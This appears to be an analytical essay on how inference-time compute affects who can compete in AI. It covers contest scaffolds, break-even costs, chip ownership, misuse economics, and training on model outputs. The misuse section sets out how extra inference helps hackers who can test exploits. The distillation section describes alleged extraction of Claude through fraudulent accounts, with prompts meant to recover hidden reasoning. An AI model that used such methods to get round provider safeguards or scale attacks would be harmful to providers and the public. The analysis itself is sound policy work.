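The search solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. These results came about four months after the companies announced theirs. DeepSeek is a developer with limited compute, not a small team, but once it published the weights, anyone who could pay for the tokens could run the same search.

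### Fifty dollars and no internet

ARC Prize's annual contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, shows how far a team can get without renting any computing while its program runs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Entries run offline, so they can't call a frontier model. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical report on the benchmark of that name, lists the hardware as four Nvidia L4 chips, which are much weaker than the H100s in large data centres.

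The 2025 winner, NVARC, solved 24% of the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. It used test-time training, adjusting the model's weights on the examples of each new puzzle before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on the benchmark's successor, reports that the model had 4 billion parameters and that NVARC was a team from Nvidia. The winner was therefore hardly a small actor. The contest price also understates what the result cost, because the $50 limit did not cover preparation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the team generated 103,000 artificial puzzles.

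Other entrants used much less compute. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and solved 8% of ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, learns each puzzle in about 20 minutes on a single gaming GPU and solved 4%. When ARC Prize announced the results in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was solving 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, so a rented model was well ahead of every Kaggle entry.

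A year later, the offline teams had closed that gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the 2026 contest, and the top competitor, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% ten months earlier, though on a different set of puzzles. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so no developer can withdraw them. They solve only one kind of puzzle, and the contestants had more than a year to study and tune for its format.

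### How long the leads lasted

| Team | Result | Cost | Model underneath | Position against the best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetiq | 54% on ARC-AGI-2 | $31 a puzzle | Gemini 3 Pro | ahead for less than four weeks |
| Land | 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 | $39 a puzzle | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 | ahead for nine days after the official result |
| NVARC | 24% on ARC-AGI-2 | $0.20 a puzzle | its own 4-billion-parameter model | behind when ARC Prize announced the result |
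| Huang and Yang | 5 of 6 Olympiad problems | perhaps $10 a run | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5 | roughly level |
| Shao and colleagues | 5 of 6 Olympiad problems | perhaps $50 to $6,400 a problem | DeepSeekMath-V2 | about four months behind |

The scaffolds lost their lead when developers released better models, but a team can move its scaffold to the new model, as Poetiq did with GPT-5.2. By doing this repeatedly, a team might stay a few weeks or months ahead of what the same model does unaided, at many times the cost. Land expects this advantage to shrink as models improve. On easy puzzles, where his system's first eight attempts agreed, extra attempts would have added almost nothing because the system got 36 of those 37 grids right.

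The developers can also copy the scaffolds. Poetiq and Land both published their code, and ARC Prize (2025) expects general improvements of this kind to move "behind the API", so customers get them as part of the model. It expects outside teams to keep an edge where they have specialist knowledge and can build a verifier for a particular task, which is expensive. ARC Prize also found that scaffolds work only where the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the subject.

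### What the developer controls

In the public run, 84% of Land's 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. He suspects that similar failures explain why ARC Prize's run cost twice as much per puzzle. He also warns that developers can change a model or retire a setting without notice, which would make his result impossible to reproduce exactly.

Land also lost some capability because of privacy measures. To protect its unpublished puzzles, ARC Prize used an OpenAI mode in which the company keeps no record of requests. That mode switched off tool calls, so GPT-5.2 could no longer run and debug its programs as it worked, and Land had to replace those attempts with programs written in one go. He thinks this was one reason for the lower score. Normally, the developer can record what a customer sends and use this to stop misuse or learn which methods work.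 Leicht warns that governments may find such monitoring attractive too, since the best answers have to pass through a few large clusters.

A developer can also refuse to sell its most capable models or features to most customers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, because Astra was the first of its models to cross the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI later limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

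Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first restricted access to it. By 12 October it had a list price and led Arena's overall ranking, which suggests the restriction may not have lasted long. Even a few weeks of early access matter if a lead lasts only nine days, as Land's did.

Competition limits a supplier's power over a small team. Land used models from three companies, and Huang and Yang's pipeline solved the same number of problems with a model from any of three companies. A team that loses one supplier can switch to another as long as the others sell something comparable. Switching doesn't help when the companies all withhold the same ability for the same reason, as they may with hacking.

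A small team can fall back on open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimates are four months behind the frontier on average. That estimate may be too low, because the gap on Epoch's capabilities index amounts to about seven months of progress at the recent rate. The lag also varies widely between tasks. On the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was still far behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026.

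### A lower barrier or a borrowed one

The barrier has fallen for someone who wants an answer. Land spent a few thousand dollars on a run that beat every commercial model, and an attempt at an Olympiad problem with Huang and Yang's method probably costs less than a textbook. Google passed Land nine days later, but that doesn't matter to such a user, because the same answers then became cheaper.

A team that uses someone else's model can't count on staying ahead of the developer, or on building a business around outperforming it. The team pays list price for every attempt, while the developer pays only for the computation and can run the same scaffold on a model it hasn't released. Ord suggests that heavier use of inference might let smaller companies compete. When training dominates costs, a developer with many customers can spread that fixed cost over all of them, but this advantage weakens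 as the cost of each answer grows. The change helps a company that runs its own model or an open one more than a team that resells a rival's tokens. A team can also use a rented model's outputs to train its own, but then it no longer avoids training.

Open weights lower the barrier more durably. Nobody can take back DeepSeekMath-V2 or the 2026 Kaggle winners, and the price of running them should fall. However, a team that relies on open models needs companies like DeepSeek to keep publishing them, and it gets each new ability late. The delay matters little for solving puzzles, but in a search for software flaws, an approved OpenAI customer could find a browser flaw, and the browser's maker could fix it, before anyone with an open model starts looking.

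## A few hard tasks or millions of tasks: how volume decides who gains

Someone looking for one software flaw can spend heavily on inference and then stop. A company that answers ten million customer emails a year pays for inference ten million times, so a few dollars per email can add up to more than the cost of training the model.

### The break-even volume

For a developer that trains a model and then runs it,

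total cost = T + N × c

where T is the cost of training, N is the number of tasks the model does in its lifetime, and c is the cost of inference per task. A developer can often lower c by raising T. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical textbook, gives the reason that volume matters: an operation spent on training improves all N answers, while an operation spent at answer time improves only one.

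In this invented example, a large developer spends $100 million on training and $1 on each task. A small developer spends $10 million on training. Its model needs 14 times as many tokens, the ratio found on GPQA Diamond, but each token costs a third as much because the model is smaller, so each task costs about $4.67. The table gives each developer's average cost per task, including training.

| Tasks in the model's lifetime | Large developer | Small developer |
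|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,001 | $104.67 |
| 1 million | $101 | $14.67 |
| 10 million | $11 | $5.67 |
| 24.5 million | $5.07 | $5.07 |
| 100 million | $2 | $4.77 |
| 1 billion | $1.10 | $4.68 |

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives the break-even volume in general form, counting output tokens instead of tasks. It is the extra cost of training divided by the saving on each unit of output:

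N* = (T₁ − T₂) / (c₂ − c₁)

T₁ and c₁ are the large developer's values, and T₂ and c₂ are the small developer's. In the example, N* is $90 million divided by $3.67, or about 25 million tasks. The small developer is cheaper below that volume, and the large developer is cheaper above it.

The break-even depends on the assumptions. At Ord's exchange rate of 27 times as many tokens, the small developer would pay $9 a task and lose its advantage at about 11 million tasks. If instead inference became five times cheaper for both developers and training costs stayed the same, the break-even would rise to about 123 million tasks. If training also became five times cheaper, the break-even would stay at its original level.

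Developers also have to choose T before they know N. Suppose a developer sees an 80% chance of 10 million tasks and a 20% chance of 200 million. The expected volume is 48 million, so the larger training run saves $86 million on average, but it has an 80% chance of losing about $53 million. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* distinguishes the expected saving from the probability of any saving. The distinction matters here because a company with plenty of capital can take the bet and survive the loss.

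Many small actors would do better to rent and avoid T. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, so its revenue was about 6.8 times its serving cost. At that markup, the large developer's $1 task would sell for $6.80. Renting would be cheaper than training the small model for anyone with fewer than about 4.7 million tasks. Training a small model would make financial sense only for between 4.7 million and 25 million tasks.

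All of this assumes the two models do equally good work. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that developers first decide what they are minimising, such as cost per query or cost per correct answer. If the small model's quality levels off below what a customer needs, its cost per acceptable answer has no limit, and the break-even calculation doesn't apply.

### What a fleet of chips can do

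If a fleet of chips performs F operations a second and each running copy of a model needs k operations a second, the fleet can run F / k copies. When k rises a hundredfold, the number of copies falls to a hundredth.

Ord applies this to an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If a developer instead reached the same capability with 100 times more inference, it could use the model for only 1% as many tasks, or keep all the copies and run each at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei estimates that current systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies would work at human speed or slower. Either way, the developer would get a hundredth as much work done each day.

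The loss is proportional for everyone. The table uses estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and adds the two rented servers that a small team would need to run one of DeepSeek's large models. It is based on an invented figure of ten copies per chip and the assumption that each owner uses every chip for inference.

| Fleet | Chips (H100 equivalents) | Copies at ten per chip | Copies at 100 times the compute |
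|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 17.4 million | 174,300 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 6.2 million | 61,500 |
| Two rented servers | 16 | 160 | 1.6 |

OpenAI has about 2.8 times as many copies as SpaceXAI in both columns, and about 109,000 times as many as the small team. Likewise, an actor with ten times as many chips as a rival does ten times as much work at any level of inference per task.

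On a single task, the same tenfold advantage raises the chance of success by only a few percentage points, about five for the o3 preview. Suppose one firm has $26,000, another has $260,000, and each must solve 1,000 of ARC Prize's puzzles with that model. The poorer firm spends $26 on each puzzle and solves about 757. The richer firm spends $260 on each and solves about 810. Now suppose there are 10,000 puzzles. At $26 each, the poorer firm can still afford only 1,000 and solves about 757, while the richer firm can afford all of them and solves about 7,570. With the same budgets and model, the gap grows from 53 puzzles to more than 6,800.

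The richer firm gets the larger advantage only if it has enough tasks worth doing. A hospital with 5,000 scans to check each month gains nothing from a fleet that could check 50,000, unless it sells the spare capacity.

Volume also determines how soon an expensive capability has a practical effect. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, extra inference widens the range of tasks AI can do, but doing those additional tasks at scale takes a great deal of compute. Ord gave 80,000 Hours the extreme example of a superhuman system that costs $1 million an hour. A six-hour demonstration at the United Nations General Assembly would cost $6 million, which a government could easily pay. Using the system to replace one full-time worker for a year, or 2,000 hours, would cost $2 billion.

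### Who owns the chips

Running millions of tasks requires many AI chips, and a few companies own most of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

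These companies are still buying. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that four of them made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting, gives $207 billion and says most of it went on chips and data centres. The table combines Finance.ua's quarterly figures with the annual plans that Fitzgerald lists.

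| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Three of the four companies had negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more, including on investments, than they brought in. The group's market value fell by almost $900 billion after the results. Even very rich companies may not be able to keep spending at this pace for long.

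OpenAI and Anthropic use large amounts of compute but own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its products, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion in total, by Tom's Hardware's count. In the spring it also agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year, Epoch AI reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

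A small actor can rent from the same companies, but not in the same quantity. At $3 an hour per chip, $1 million rents about 38 chips for a year. OpenAI's budget for 2026 is 50,000 times as large. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and its customers still want more than it can supply. A team can probably find a few servers for next week, but if it suddenly needs 100,000 chips, it will be competing with buyers who reserved theirs more than a year ago.

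### Software or hammers

Researchers disagree about how heavier inference affects the structure of the industry. Ord compares the old business of selling language models to selling software. A word processor is expensive to write, but each extra copy costs almost nothing to distribute, so the company can set a low price to attract as many customers as possible. Few customers have reason to choose the third-best product, so only a handful of companies survive. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if most of the cost moves into inference, the business becomes more like making hammers, where each one costs money to produce. A smaller company can then compete, because its larger rivals also have to pay for every hammer they make.

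In the invented example, the small developer pays $5.67 a task at 10 million tasks, about 21% more than the $4.67 it would pay with unlimited volume. The large developer pays $11 a task at 10 million tasks, eleven times its minimum. Several small developers could therefore each survive on 10 million tasks, while a large one needs hundreds of millions. But a large developer with that many tasks can charge less than $4.67 and still make a profit, so the small ones depend on it keeping prices high.

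*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same rise in costs. It argues that the persistently high cost per token of large models pushes the business towards a few companies with a lot of capital. It also argues that the market is splitting between small models that will run very cheaply on ordinary devices and a few centralised systems that will sell expensive reasoning to businesses.

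Nathan Lambert also expects a split, but thinks large companies have the advantage in cheap tasks. His Interconnects essay *Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies* relies on the business writer Ben Thompson's Aggregation Theory, which holds that when serving one more user costs almost nothing, most of the value goes to the few companies that gather the users. Lambert expects the cost of an average chatbot question to fall close to zero and advertising to pay for it. Most people will never learn which model to choose or how long it should think, so the product has to decide for them, and companies that already have the users keep them. He is less sure about expensive tasks, where high costs might stop any one company from dominating, with one firm leading in agents and another in code.

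A reader commenting on Lambert's essay points out that a market can have few sellers even when each sale costs something. Electricity companies are an example, because their fixed costs are so large compared with the cost of serving one more home. The ratio of fixed to marginal cost is therefore more informative than whether the marginal cost is zero, and it can be roughly checked using Anthropic's accounts.

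| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

In early 2025, Anthropic's economics resembled a manufacturer's, with 88 cents of every dollar going on serving customers. A year later that had fallen to 15 cents, closer to the economics of software, and at least two-thirds of its compute bill went on training, research and its own use of Claude. This doesn't refute Ord, whose prediction depended on most new compute going into answering customers, which has not happened at Anthropic. Scarcity may also have raised the margin, since a company that cannot meet demand can charge more, and Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink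 as new hardware arrives.

Those high margins leave room for others to undercut Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, looks at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. It reports a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of suppliers' squared percentage shares) of about 1,150, which is equivalent to eight or nine suppliers of equal size. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. These figures overstate open models' share of the whole market because they exclude developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But they show that smaller companies can sell inference in volume to customers who are free to switch.

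The paper finds much more concentration in the layer below, where the three largest cloud companies hold 63% of the market. Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers may see a variety of models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. Anthropic's compute bill was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A growing share of what customers pay for AI may therefore reach the owners and makers of chips, whichever model they choose.

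Ord and Lambert disagree less about users. Ord notes that until recently anyone could get the best model in the world for $20 a month, and he thinks that period is over. Whether an expensive tier is good business depends on how many customers upgrade. A tier at ten times the price earns more than the one below it if more than a tenth of customers take it.

Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend at least $10 million, according to Hindustan Times. Raising the spending threshold a hundredfold leaves about one customer in 48, or roughly one in seven for each tenfold increase. That is above Ord's break-even of one in ten, so the largest customers are probably the more valuable group. They may be buying more tasks rather than better answers to each one, and the filing's totals don't show which. Either way, they get more from the same models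 than a customer who can afford $20.

### Misuse as a low-volume task

Criminals and terrorists often need only a few answers, so Ord argues that inference scaling may increase some kinds of misuse. Leicht thinks it will help prevent misuse in the short term. He assumes that most misusers have little money and would use a cheap tool but not pay for large amounts of computing. If the best answers need a big cluster, these people have to go through one of a few services, which have strong safeguards and good commercial and legal reasons not to help them.

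Price is a weak barrier for a single task. The AI Security Institute caps each run at its simulated network attack at 100 million tokens. At October 2026 list prices for output tokens, that many tokens cost $87 with the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $5,000 with GPT-6 Astra. A criminal who expects to extort money from a company could afford either. Leicht's second assumption, that a few services control access, has also weakened for open-weight models, which anyone can run on rented servers, but it still holds for the strongest closed models.

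Extra inference helps most when the user can check the answers, which is much easier for some kinds of misuse than others. An attacker can run a program against a test computer to see whether it breaks in, so thousands of failed attempts use only tokens, but testing a thousand recipes for a pathogen takes laboratory work, materials and skill for each one. Ord's example of chemical and biological weapons therefore probably supports his argument less well than hacking would.

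Hacking results also depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plateaued at a low level in the institute's exercise, so an attacker with only that model would gain little from a larger budget. Open-weight models lag behind the leading models, which gives defenders time to repair flaws first.

Leicht's argument is stronger for misuse that needs volume. A fraudster holding a million convincing conversations at 10 cents each would pay $100,000. If convincing people took a hundred times as much inference, the bill would be $10 million, and fraud on that scale would need the same chips as a legitimate business. Leicht expects this protection to fade as costs fall. He worries that lawmakers will use the quiet period to write broad exemptions for open models into laws meant to deal with risks several years away.

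Authorities would also find it hard to notice a single heavy use. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, a question that uses a million times as much takes a billion. Ord describes GPT-4 as having trained on about 10 trillion words, and generating a token takes about a third of the compute of training on one, so the question would use less than 0.01% of the training run's compute. Rules that count training compute would not cover it. Ord thinks that requiring cloud companies to know their customers could still give governments some control, although less than before.

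He is more worried about a developer, or its government, doing this with a model that nobody outside can use. An answer that takes a million times the usual inference uses as much compute as a million ordinary answers. OpenAI has about a billion users, so it could produce such an answer for its own use with the compute it needs to answer one question each from a thousandth of them. The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the market, so a company that kept its most expensive setting for internal work could go well beyond what its customers see without having to tell anyone.

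## What happens when inference is used to build the next model

A developer that uses a million times the usual computation on an answer can then train a better model on the result. Ord calls this inference-during-training, as distinct from the inference that serves users after release. The developer pays for it once and everyone who later uses the model benefits, so the recurring cost of long reasoning becomes a fixed cost again. Under the break-even formula, this favors a developer with many users.

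### Synthetic data

The simplest method is to have a model write training text for its successor. Ord thinks the quality of available text limits developers more than the quantity. The internet still holds about 30 times as much unused text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4. Yet court documents show that Meta trained on LibGen, a Russian repository of copyrighted books, because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level without it.

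In mathematics and programming, a developer can run a reasoning model many times on each problem, check the proofs or programs, and add the best ones to the next model's pre-training data. Essays can't be checked this way, but Ord suggests that a developer could still have a model write many of them, edit them heavily, grade them and keep the best. It could also have the model grade human writing and throw out the bad documents.

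The average number of tokens needed to produce a correct solution is the length of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and 1% of attempts succeed, each correct solution takes a million tokens. If 10% succeed, it takes 100,000. A developer with ten times a rival's compute and a model that succeeds ten times as often therefore collects 100 times as many correct solutions. More attempts don't help either developer with problems its model can't solve, and an unreliable verifier lets wrong solutions into the next model's training data.

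Ord expects synthetic data alone to do little more than let developers resume scaling up pre-training. That would mainly help the companies that can afford the largest training runs.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also requires inference, because the model learns from its own attempts. It writes a batch of solutions to each problem, a verifier grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights before the model writes the next batch.

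In reinforcement learning, each attempt teaches the model little, because a pass-or-fail mark on a 10,000-token solution carries at most one bit of information, whereas pre-training corrects the model's guess at every token. xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Ord, this does not seem to have improved the model significantly. If other developers get equally poor returns, a developer that can't afford such a run loses little. Grok 4 is only one case, though, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size.

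### AlphaGo Zero

Iterated distillation and amplification is more ambitious. A developer amplifies a model by giving it much more inference, then distils the result by training a new model to give the same answers without the extra inference. The developer then repeats the cycle with the new model. Several researchers came up with the idea independently, including Paul Christiano, who was working on AI safety.

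DeepMind used it in 2017 to build AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. Ord describes the process:

1. The first network, M0, starts with random weights. Given a position on the board, it estimates which moves a skilled player would choose and how likely the player to move is to win.
2. Two copies of M0 play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a program called Monte Carlo tree search looks many moves ahead, calling the network thousands of times to suggest moves and judge positions. The network plays much better with the search than without it.
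3. DeepMind trains the network on these games. Its move predictions shift towards the moves the search chose, and its estimates of who will win shift towards the actual results. The improved network is M1.
4. M1 guides the search in the next 25,000 games. The search is stronger because M1's suggestions are better, so M2 learns from better play, and so on.

Suppose a game lasts 200 moves and the search calls the network 1,000 times per move. A round of 25,000 games then takes 5 billion calls to produce 5 million training positions.

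After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord infers that this took about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes. The table gives the players' Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the results of games between them.

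| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

In the Elo formula, every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. With search, the final network was favored by about 200,000 to 1 over the same network without search, which would have lost about 98% of its games to AlphaGo Lee. Distillation had moved enough skill into the network for it to play like a professional without search, but superhuman play still required search on every move. Someone who stole the network but could afford only one call per move would have had a good player, and would have needed to pay for the search to have the best player in the world.

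### From Go to language

To apply the method to language models, a developer could start with a model like GPT-4o and amplify it by training it to reason at length, as o1 does. The developer would then train a new model to give answers of the same quality without the long reasoning. If that worked, each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run, and the developer could repeat the process many times.

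This is easier in Go, where the rules decide who won, so DeepMind could train the network to judge positions from actual game results. Programs can similarly check formal proofs and some code, but for most other language-model work another model has to judge, and its mistakes would become training data for the next round. Self-play also gives a Go network an opponent of its own strength, so every game is about the right difficulty. For language models, someone has to produce new tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible.

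Amplification also has to keep producing better answers than the current model gives unaided. Search still added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero at the end of training. Language models often stop improving when they reason for longer, and sometimes get worse, which leaves little to distil. Some gains from long reasoning may also be impossible to distil into short answers, because a multi-step calculation needs its intermediate results.

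Ord is unsure that the method will transfer. He warns that distillation may plateau early, require a larger model in every round, take too long, or need years of engineering. He also thinks it might work only in mathematics and coding. In October 2025 he wrote that the lack of any known success with language models should make people cautious.

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data. He found that developers were building smaller models that cost less to run, and that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. Both changes would make training data cheaper to generate. But the factor of 73 is unstable. It rises to 32,000 when the trends are weighted by their precision, mostly because o1 was so expensive, and drops to 27 when the score level that o1 distorts is left out.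 The 5- to 10-fold annual fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for whole benchmarks is probably a safer guide. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions are in place, but his data cannot show whether any company is running the loop.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer with little compute can also distil someone else's model. Strictly, distillation trains a small model on the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next token. But companies also use the word for training on the larger model's written answers, which anyone with API access can collect.

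Epoch AI thinks this helps compute-poor developers more than either inventing better methods or copying them. Frontier companies spend most of their compute on experiments and can run far more of them than a rival with less compute. They also pay better, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power. Copying works to some extent. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But a developer that copies a method still has to launch its own training run, which might take three months, and frontier companies can copy from it in turn.

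Distillation gives a developer some of the benefit of a training run it couldn't afford. The table compares DeepSeek's R1 with four of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models that were further trained on R1's outputs. Sizes are in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. MATH is a set of competition problems easier than those in the AIME.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
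|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model, about a twenty-fifth the size of R1, scored 13 points lower than R1 on MATH and 51 points lower on the AIME. Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. The analyst finds this difference suspicious because it suggests that the gains are partly specific to the tests. Broader comparisons indicate smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks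 with a sixth of the training tokens. That sixfold saving is an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because the developers changed other things too.

The data needed is modest. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Buying that much output from Claude Opus 5.5 at its October 2026 list price would cost $80,000. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. One pass over the data therefore takes a 32-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in nine days at its peak rate. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 5,000 times as much compute. The buyer still needs a pre-trained model to start from, but Alibaba and others publish those.

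Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, partly through resellers that replaced each banned account with a new one. The table adds a rough token count based on 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

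| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | coding agents, tool use |

Lambert thinks data on MiniMax's scale could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek allegedly collected only a small amount, less than it used to distil R1, but volume may matter less for what it wanted. Its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would partly get around the hiding of a model's chain of thought. They also asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which would give DeepSeek a verifier for reinforcement learning in subjects where no program can check the result.

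Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, using IP addresses, request records and, in some cases, help from other companies. Outsiders cannot check this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also uses the case to support export controls on chips, arguing that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. That seems doubtful for collecting outputs and fine-tuning on them, which take little compute. Pre-training the underlying model and running large-scale reinforcement learning do need many chips. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says frontier companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

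Distilled models are brittle, and leading developers can withhold their best models. Epoch AI adds that a developer still has to build its own tasks and do its own reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works in many settings. The essay's author "weakly" guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller, so a developer with a tenth of the compute might perform as if it had a third or a half. The savings can be much larger for a narrow set of skills.

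The record of open models fits this estimate. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes an annual index of AI progress, reports that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Many open models come from developers with little compute, who are the most likely to distil, and open models stayed close to the frontier over this period without catching up.

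### Agents that do AI research

Frontier companies can also use inference for the research itself by running AI agents that write code, launch experiments and analyse the results. Anthropic published figures on this use in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

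Anthropic also rated its research work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the areas measured had reached AL5. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records.

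The number of chips needed to run 30,000 agents is not public. If each chip ran ten agents, an invented figure used for illustration, they would occupy 3,000 chips, less than 0.3% of what Anthropic probably has. An outsider renting those chips at $3 an hour each would pay about $79 million a year.

Small teams can run agents too, and a well-defined research question can be cheap to work on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine parallel agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours of work for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Many companies and universities could afford that. But the agents could measure their progress with a score, which isn't available in much of AI research.

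Faster agents also leave other work waiting. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If agents do half of the work 12 times faster, overall speed rises only 1.85 times, and even infinitely fast agents could at most double it. If they do 80% of the work 12 times faster, overall speed rises 3.75 times.

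Using inference to build the next model probably favours developers with more compute. Agents don't remove the wait for experiments to run, and a developer with less compute has fewer chips to run them on. If waiting takes up half of its research time but only a fifth of a frontier company's, the same agents would speed up its research half as much.

### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

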